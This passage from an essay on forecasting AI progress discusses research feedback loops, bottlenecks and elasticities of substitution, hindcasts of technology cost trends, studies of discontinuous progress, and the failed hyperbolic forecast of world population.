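Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. Suppose φ is 0, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 1.1%. The total is then 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so growth fades unless an outside input keeps rising.

A bottleneck in this model is a link that weakens as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider several.

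- *Human labour* holds research back if AI can do only some of the work. It might write code well but judge poorly which ideas are worth trying.
- *Experimental compute* matters if better ideas still have to wait for tests. One estimate they cite is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.
- *Inference compute*, the computing power that runs finished models, limits how many AI researchers a developer can employ. More of it doesn't always help. When METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from paying people.
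- *Data* can limit capability even when algorithms improve. Some researchers believe that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is really better data. Others find that newer algorithms mostly get more out of the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

Training compute could be another bottleneck if new algorithms work best in large models. In the extreme case, algorithms improve capability only as long as computing power keeps up with them. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would then stall, however good its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because computing power was growing, and might look for different ones if that growth stopped.

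AI may also speed up only part of the work. If a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute that one of them needs, total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and for a while it would look just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

To test whether the loop is strong enough, they rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

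λ/(1−φ) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability).

On a steady growth path, λ/(1−φ) equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The estimate of the last factor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling training compute is worth about seven points, and assumes that tripling efficiency is worth the same. The loop then sustains itself if a seven-point gain roughly triples research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

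Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, so they estimate it roughly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough but seem to be getting stronger.

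This is a reasonable first estimate, but plausible changes to its assumptions could move it either way. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers' work, which is one input to research. If experiments are the other half of the input and σ is 0.5, quadrupling the engineers' output raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and if the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%. The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if research effort still only tripled. The calculation shows what AI companies would need to measure, but it is too imprecise to rule out that the loop is already strong enough.

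If research effort jumps fourfold once, progress speeds up at first and then slows again as ideas get harder to find. Observers could therefore measure a real acceleration, like the one METR reports at Anthropic, even if the total elasticity is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a financial feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue and that revenue funds more chips and data. They leave it out of the calculation because it works more slowly. Finally, they allow that AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. The capability behind AI research could then accelerate with little effect on the economy.

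### Weak links

Jones expects AI to affect the economy slowly, even though he accepts that its capabilities will keep growing very rapidly (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). He argues that most output depends on a chain of tasks, and the slowest tasks limit the whole. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

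Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this with a CES function that has many tasks instead of two inputs. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American output. Making it infinitely productive would raise total output by 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the paper's preferred value. Doing the same for half of all paid work, which makes up a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

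Their evidence for a low σ comes partly from studies of labour and capital, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and partly from computers. Computing power has become far more abundant since 2000, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We would expect this if other tasks limited output once computing became cheap and abundant.

In a full simulation, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If this cycle continues at the historical pace of American business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

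Both results depend on Φ, which plays the same role as the total elasticity. It is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth is Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth, which is assumed to be 1%. Growth in the slow case therefore approaches 19% a year, although it takes centuries to get close. If Φ were 0.90, growth would approach 9%.

The simulation also suggests a limit to what forecasters can learn from a trend. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow case under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, they approach this without reaching it, or people keep 3% of tasks permanently. Growth eventually explodes in one run and falls back towards 0.5% in another, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

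The figures are preliminary, and one input is weak. Jones and Tonetti measured how fast firms had automated tasks in the past by asking ChatGPT to estimate when machines had taken over each task on a set of lists. For the private business sector, they conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

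Critics have mostly attacked the model's assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back. He also doubts that λ and φ would stay the same if AI helped scientists find and combine earlier work. This again applies the Lucas critique to parameters that economists had hoped were stable. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a better model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows.

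For AI research, the most detailed reply is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It calculates that, with equal weights and fixed computing power, the usual estimates of σ would let AI progress become at most twice as fast at σ = 0.5, about six times as fast at 0.71 and 32 times as fast at 0.83. Forethought considers a limit below ten implausible, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early.

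Several of its other arguments challenge the evidence for low values of σ. Economists typically measured σ when the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also studied the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and estimates of σ move closer to 1. Finally, better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, so the input assumed to be fixed can effectively grow.

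A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Forethought replies that such experiments became scarcer over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the number of researchers was also rising and may have made up for the scarcity.

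Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower value, 1,000 times as much thinking makes research about 10 times faster, compared with 32 times at σ = 1. A million times as much thinking makes it 24 times faster instead of 1,000 times. Limited computing power might therefore do little to stop an acceleration early on but a great deal later. The same analysis gives a 10% to 40% chance that algorithms alone deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance to a milder event, in which better software produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one year.

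Both sides infer σ partly from how computing's share of income or spending changes as it gets cheaper. Its share of income fell in the economy as a whole, which points to a σ below 1, but its share of spending rose in the four AI companies that Whitfill and Wu studied, which points to a σ above 1. Both estimates may be right, because an AI laboratory can use extra computing power in ways that a hospital or a building firm can't. Jones's argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of economic growth than of AI progress.

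Even when tasks are strong complements, the limit on output can rise quickly if people are left with fewer and fewer of them. In the Jones and Tonetti model, halving the share of tasks left to people multiplies output by 2^(1/(1−σ)), or about 2.7 at σ = 0.3, because everyone moves to the remaining tasks. This assumes that people are equally good at every task and that machines do the rest almost without limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model of AI research on this idea, in which a better AI does more work per chip and also takes over tasks that only people could do before. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process. But it suggests that the outcome depends on how fast people's share of tasks shrinks as well as on σ.

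### Why good causal models fail

All these models require the forecaster to know which new factor is coming. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied forecasting without that knowledge. In books and papers from the 1990s on, including *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), they argued that when economic forecasts fail badly, the main cause is a shift in the average level or growth rate of a series. Poorly estimated coefficients and missing variables do much less harm as long as those averages don't change.

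Suppose a causal model correctly describes a series that fluctuates around 100 and closes half of any gap to that average each year. A new factor then raises the average to 120, and the series settles there. The model still uses the old average, so it predicts that the series will fall halfway back to 100 the next year, to 110. The series stays at 120, and the model repeats the same error of 10 every year, even though it had the right causes and coefficients before the change.

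The same happens with growth rates. Suppose a model predicts that progress grows each year by 4% plus twice the growth rate of research spending. If spending grows by 3%, the model predicts 10% growth. If a new input adds 5 percentage points, every forecast is 5 points too low, even though spending has exactly the same effect as in the model.

One of their cases is the British demand for money in the 1980s. Economists had a good model of how much money people kept in cash and current accounts. Then banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and people kept far more in them than the model predicted. Economists later repaired the model by adding the new interest rate, which they could do only because they had worked out what had changed.

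Clements and Hendry recommend methods that adapt quickly after a shift. A forecaster can predict that next year's growth will equal last year's, or add the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the example above, the corrected model would predict 15 points after a single miss. These methods keep the forecaster from repeating the error, though they don't predict the shift.

But a quick method also reacts to noise. Suppose annual growth varies randomly around an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the average then rises to 15. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points, of three forecasts of next year's growth.

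| Forecast | No shift | After one year at the new rate | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 20 years | 3.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Average of the last 4 years | 3.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Last year's growth | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The long average has low variance but becomes badly biased after a shift, while last year's figure has almost no bias but high variance. The four-year average is nearly as good as the long one when there is no shift, and it recovers within four years when there is. With this much noise, a single reading can't confirm that a shift has occurred, so a forecaster using the long average can't tell right away when to switch.

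In this example, last year's growth is a better guide than the 20-year average only if the shift exceeds about 3 points, or one standard deviation of the yearly noise. The best method therefore depends on how often technologies go through shifts that large, which we can't learn from a formal model.

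## Tests of extrapolation across many technologies

Researchers have tested how well extrapolation works in practice, including during large shifts, by running *hindcasts*. In a hindcast, they fit a method to early data and score its forecasts against later data they already have. A single technology yields too few forecasts to judge a method, so the most useful studies pool dozens of technologies.

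### Cost against time, or against production

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They measured progress as the fall in inflation-adjusted unit cost and tested six formulas, two of which matter most here.

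In its general form, Moore's law makes cost fall by the same percentage every year:

cost = B e^(−mt).

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aeroplanes, makes cost fall by the same percentage each time cumulative production x (all the units made so far) doubles:

cost = B x^(−w).

People often interpret Wright's law as learning by doing. Under Moore's law, progress depends only on time. Of the other four formulas, one used annual instead of cumulative production, to capture economies of scale. Another added a one-year delay to Wright's law, and two combined simpler formulas.

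For each technology, Nagy and colleagues fitted every formula to the data before a given year and forecast costs for all later years. They then repeated this with different starting years. They measured errors as differences in the logarithm of cost, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half the true cost. Across 37,745 errors, the square root of the error grew roughly linearly with the forecasting horizon. It started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the formula, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 for each additional year ahead.

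With typical values of 0.175 and 0.025, and logarithms to base 10, a forecast is off by about 10% after one year, 23% after five and 50% after ten. After 20 years, it is off by a factor of nearly three.

Wright's law did best. Moore's law had slightly larger errors at long horizons, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. After ten years, even a formula with the highest starting error and the fastest growth in error would be off by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 1.4 for one with the lowest of both. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

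Wright's law predicts the cost at a given level of production, so the hindcasts also gave it some advantage by using the production that actually followed. A real forecaster would have to predict production too.

The economist William Nordhaus's formula, which used both time and cumulative production, did worst. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had such large and erratic errors that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. When time and production rise together, the data can't show how much each contributed to progress, and a small chance fluctuation in the early years can cause the formula to attribute nearly all the progress to the wrong one.

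Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A e^(gt), then substituting production for time in Moore's law gives Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of w clustered tightly around m/g.

Suppose cost has fallen by 10% a year while cumulative production doubled every three years. Each doubling has therefore cut the cost by 27%, and both laws fit this history perfectly. The table shows what they predict if production starts to grow at a different pace.

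| Cumulative production now doubles every | Cost after ten years under Moore's law | Cost after ten years under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% of today's | 21% of today's |
| 3 years (as before) | 35% | 35% |
| 6 years | 35% | 59% |

A new subsidy or a shortage of materials could change production in this way. But Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth. The test therefore gives good evidence that either law works while production keeps growing exponentially, but very little evidence about which to trust when that growth changes.

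*How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) later reached a similar conclusion using 51 products and technologies. In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two laws is therefore not evidence that a forecast is reliable.

### How forecast errors grow

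Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used only Moore's law, but changed how it handles departures from the trend. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which implies that such departures are temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a *random walk with drift*, in which each year's log cost equals last year's plus an average change and a random shock, so each shock has a permanent effect on cost.

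Suppose a technology gets 10% cheaper each year and should now cost $100, but a shortage has pushed the price to $120. The straight line predicts $90 for next year, and the random walk predicts $108. Like the methods that Clements and Hendry recommend, the random walk adjusts immediately to a jump in level. Its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

The model also gives a formula for its own errors. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of yearly changes in the record, and h the number of years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

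(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m).

The h inside the brackets comes from shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date, and no amount of past data can remove this term. The h²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, because an average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for h years multiplies that variance by h². The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate.

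For a five-year forecast from a 20-year record, the bracket is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25. Multiplying by 19/17 gives 7.0, so the typical error is √7.0, or about 2.6 K. For a six-year record, the bracket is 5 + 25/6 = 9.2, multiplying by 5/3 gives 15.3, and the typical error is 3.9 K.

Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies. One reason is that costs that fall unusually fast in one year tend to do so in the next as well. Farmer and Lafond represented this with a correlation parameter θ, which changes the bracket to

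[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

A value of 0.63 matched the observed errors well at horizons from 1 to 20 years. The last row below uses the estimated K for solar panels, 0.15.

| Five-year forecast | From 20 yearly changes | From 6 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated shocks (h) | 5 | 5 |
| Error in the trend (h²/m) | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| Typical error if θ = 0 | 2.6 K | 3.9 K |
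| Typical error if θ = 0.63 | 3.5 K | 5.0 K |
| The same as a factor, if K = 0.15 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The figures with correlation are approximate, particularly for the six-year record. The value of θ is also somewhat suspect, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors. When they estimated it from the individual series, they got about 0.25. Short series make that estimate unreliable, but changes in the underlying trend could also have enlarged the errors, in which case the chosen θ would partly reflect those changes.

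Many AI series are no longer than the six-year record, and forecasts that start from a recent acceleration use even less data. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, for instance, rests on about a year of data since the change. With three yearly changes or fewer, the formula doesn't give a finite error.

Testing more models from the same period adds little to an estimate of the long-run rate of progress. In a random walk, the estimated trend is the total change from the first reading to the last, divided by the time between them, so the readings in between don't affect it. Testing twenty models released over two years, rather than only the first and last, can still average out measurement error and give a better idea of how noisy progress is.

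Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the volatility K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in log cost, so a technology whose cost halves every year would have a K of about 0.55. Extrapolating five years ahead from six years of such data predicts a 32-fold fall in cost, with a typical error of a factor of 8.5 even if θ is 0. The cost could easily fall 4-fold or 270-fold, putting progress about three years behind or ahead of the forecast.

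These hindcasts are only a rough guide to AI, because they used unit costs rather than benchmark scores or time horizons, and DNA sequencing was the only technology in the sample that improved so quickly. But AI forecasters who extend a short series and report a much narrower range should be able to explain why their trend is steadier than those in the sample.

Farmer and Lafond also tested whether ignoring older data improves forecasts. They compared records of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, and the forecast errors shrank as the record grew, by about as much as they would if each technology's trend were constant. If growth rates had often shifted by a lot, including older data should have hurt the forecasts more. For these technologies, averaging over a longer record was usually better. Fewer than a third of them had enough data to test records longer than 16 changes, so the test can't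 rule out that very old data make forecasts worse.

At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The difference wasn't statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that there were fewer technologies to test.

### What the error bands leave out

The hindcasts for these technologies span several clear trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model the breaks, but the errors they measured include the resulting misses. They conclude that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a strong reason not to dismiss extrapolation merely because trends sometimes break.

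These studies are a weaker reply to someone who can name the new factor. Suppose one forecast in ten runs into a new factor and misses by three times as much as the others. The typical error across all the forecasts is then √(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9), or 1.34 times the ordinary error. A forecaster who has no information about whether a new factor is coming should use that figure, but one who knows it is coming should use 3, which makes the error band more than twice as wide, and may also have to move the central forecast. The studies can't be used to estimate that multiplier of 3, because they don't record which errors had a new cause.

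Nagy and colleagues could test only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, measured in a unit that kept its meaning. This requirement probably excluded a disproportionate share of trend breaks, because technologies that failed early rarely leave such records and those that changed beyond recognition have no constant unit.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They applied this filter to the full record, including the years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in its early years couldn't have known that it would be dropped. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three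 for several decades.

Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results don't depend on which data they include. But the published error bands describe technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster can't be sure that a new technology will too.

The 53 technologies are also less varied than they might seem, since 39 of them are labeled as chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data, a category that includes metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so those series stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of a major raw material. With a few more years of data, we might have learned a lot about how cost curves respond to a shortage.

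Selection can also make progress look worse than it is. *Metric selection bias* argues against using the slowdown in Moore's law as evidence of general stagnation, because writers choose Moore's law for its extraordinary past. A trend picked because it has been unusually fast is more likely to slow than one picked at random, even if nothing new has happened. The same caution applies to AI benchmarks that became popular because scores on them were rising quickly.

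Recent work has extended these tests from costs to adoption. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) covers many studies that each compare curves on a single technology. In one, the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve, beat the logistic curve for fuel cells. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) fitted another asymmetric S-curve to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Its central forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when adoption had reached only 5% of its final level. The range for an individual technology can still be wide. The paper's 90% interval for world solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

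Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that the standard ways of fitting an S-curve tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is visible. This supports METR's decision not to fit S-curves to early AI data, and suggests that such fits will tend to predict a plateau too soon. But this sample is also selective, because Wagenvoort required complete S-curves and removed the years in which a technology was dying out. He discusses nuclear energy separately as a case of outside disruption. The factor of two therefore applies to technologies whose growth continued until it levelled off.

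*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this research at the University of Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford). According to INET Oxford's own summary, rates of progress in many technologies are persistent enough to use for forecasting. Researchers are also starting to examine causes. One study that Lafond cites, from 2022, uses the Second World War as a natural experiment to test whether higher demand lowers costs. In wartime, governments order more weapons whether or not they are getting cheaper, which helps separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time. INET Oxford now plans to study how quickly AI spreads and improves, which may eventually make it possible to put error bands on AI forecasts.

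### The search for sudden jumps

The cost studies mix breaks with ordinary noise. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked specifically for breaks. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later. Those five years brought 100 years' worth of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts would count a 95-year jump.

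*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| Event | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | The tallest structure reached 62.5 metres, after taking 7,000 years to go from 5 to 13 |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship |
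| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | A short message no longer took over a week by ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | It restored the link, after the first cable had failed within about a month |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The crossing was about four times as fast as by the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge | Its main span was far longer than earlier bridges led one to expect |
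| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight rose to about 4,500 times that of TNT, from about twice |
| The Paris Gun, First World War | Shells rose about 25 miles, against an earlier record of about 1 mile |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York took 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | It worked above 90 kelvin, when the record a year earlier was around 30 |

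About half of these events involved a kind of technology that was new to the measure. Some of them could have been predicted by tracking the new technology as it improved, instead of plotting only the current record. Aeroplanes had been improving steadily for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way, and by then they were much faster than ships. Grace argues that someone who tracked rockets separately could also have predicted the jump from missiles, because a rocket can't coast across an ocean unless it is already travelling at several thousand miles an hour.

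Other jumps had little to do with new knowledge. The ship *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun's designers sacrificed accuracy and payload for range, apparently to frighten Parisians.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past progress and the measure used. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the growth of warships better. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons greatly increased explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

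Critics of this kind of study object that almost any development looks continuous if someone finds the right data afterwards. British ships, for example, could have grown steadily in size and still shocked people in Japan. This is a fair point about consequences, but a forecaster extending a particular curve still needs to know how often such curves jump.

AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group started with cases that people thought might be discontinuous. It found them through its own searches and by offering a bounty for suggestions, then looked for measures with enough data. It describes the results as a loose upper bound. However, some records covered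 only a short period and may not show earlier jumps.

The definition makes jumps hard to find in fast trends. If a quantity doubles every year, ten years' progress is a 1,024-fold gain, so a sudden 100-fold gain would fall short of the ten-year threshold for even a moderate jump. This matters for AI, where AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either chess ratings or the image-recognition results of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network. The study also covers only unexpectedly fast progress, so it doesn't show how often a shortage stops a trend.

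Sharp changes in growth rate often coincided with jumps, which may be the most useful finding for forecasters. The growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. A large jump is therefore a reason to take seriously the possibility that growth will be faster from then on, rather than resume its old pace from a higher level. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. There are also counterexamples, such as the height of structures. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly 4,000 years.

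To get a sample less biased toward discontinuities, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for them. He read about each technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He considered the discontinuity big in 12 technologies, or 24% of the sample.

Sempere guessed that a third of the big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves 4 of 50, or about 10% after rounding up. AI Impacts' earlier work gives this guess some support. It had already studied eight of the technologies on his list, nearly all of which he rated as plausible big discontinuities, and had confirmed three. Eight cases are too few to show whether the guess is right, and the list is biased because Wikipedia's editors tend to include inventions that became famous.

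Sempere also estimated that the jumps took an average of 88 years to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the technology's origin, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that will have a jump at some point, and 0.1% a year for one picked at random. The second figure equals AI Impacts' average, but this is weak confirmation because AI Impacts included long stretches of ancient history, while Sempere's result depends on his choice to start in 1750.

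At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large, clear jump within 20 years is about 2%. Sempere put AI's chance of ever having one at about 30%, higher than the usual 10%, but he based this on judgement rather than deriving it from the data. He also acknowledged that such rates might hold only while people are doing the research.

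## Historical trends that met a new factor

Pooled tests don't record why individual forecasts missed. A single trend can show why if someone published a forecast, a new factor then appeared, and enough time has passed to see the result. World population is an unusually good example because its best-known forecast was for a specific day.

### World population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students published a formula for world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 population estimates from between the time of Christ and 1958, a period in which growth had become much faster. The year came from the fit, but according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), the day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

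Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster argued that people are different: they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may get better at feeding and protecting itself. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then dN/dt = N²/C, and solving this equation gives a hyperbola,

N = C / (T − t),

where C is a constant and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. The fitted version, with t in years, was

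N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Under this formula, each doubling takes about half the time left. In 1960 nearly 67 years were left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after that about 17. The table compares the formula with the World Bank's counts from FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual count (billions) | Actual relative to formula |
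|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% higher |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.06 | 13% higher |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.30 | 5% higher |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | 11% lower |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 70% lower |

The formula underestimated world population for more than 30 years, and the actual count fell below its predictions only around 1994. In the 1970s and 1980s, the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

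The growth rate had changed much earlier. It peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and was below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula requires growth of 1.55% in 1963, 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth dropped below the required rate around 1975, but by then the population was so far above the formula's prediction that it took nearly 20 more years to fall below it. Comparing growth rates instead of totals could have revealed the problem that much sooner.

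Rapid population growth met a new factor when births began to fall. Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* describes a pattern seen in many countries. At first, birth and death rates are both high and the population barely grows. Then health improves and deaths fall while births stay high, so the population grows quickly. Later births fall too, and growth slows or stops. In Sweden, deaths began to fall around 1800, but births did not begin to fall until the 1860s. Our World in Data's *Global fertility has halved* gives three main reasons for the fall in births: women gained more education and paid work, fewer children died, and raising a child became more expensive.

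This broke the link that the hyperbola depended on. Larger and richer populations were still better at keeping people alive, but people in them chose to have fewer children.

The direction of this change was foreseeable by 1960, when births had already fallen in England and Sweden and demographers had described the transition in general terms. NCPA, an American policy institute, credits the scientist Edward Deevey with predicting that year that world population would follow an S-curve and level off. Von Foerster didn't believe in his own date either. TIME (1960) reported that he used the formula to argue for a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate control on population such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. He was right to focus on births, though they fell in most countries without such a tax.

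The timing was much harder to predict. Smil (1998) writes that United Nations demographers, who knew the theory well, had expected the population to grow 1.73% a year in the early 1990s. In 1994 they cut this to 1.57%, but the actual figure was 1.48%.

Von Foerster put the date at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, and calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These error margins were based on how well the formula fitted the past, so they couldn't account for a fall in births that had hardly begun to affect the world total.

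Yakovenko has since refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He plots 1/N instead of the population N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line heading for zero and makes departures from it easy to see. He finds that the straight line fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Around 1700, growth became roughly four times as fast as the earlier curve implied, and after 2000 the points bend away from zero. He replaces the hyperbola's infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, using a formula that physicists apply to quantities that approach zero without crossing it.

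Yakovenko's new forecast already looks doubtful. The World Bank counted 8.215 billion people in 2025, about 75 million more than a year earlier, so the population has probably passed the maximum he predicted. His curve rounds off the hyperbola smoothly but contains no birth or death rates, which a forecaster needs in order to know how long the slowdown will take.

### The same break in world output

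Extrapolations of world output had the same weakness, because for most of history higher output led to a larger population. Open Philanthropy notes that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending that pattern suggests 30% annual growth within a few decades.

A model by David Roodman, one of Davidson's colleagues, shows what happens if a forecaster extends the curve past the demographic transition. In this model, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Output was far higher in 2020 than in most of the 20th century, so the model's median forecast for growth that year was 7%, even with data through 2019. World output had grown by only about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades.

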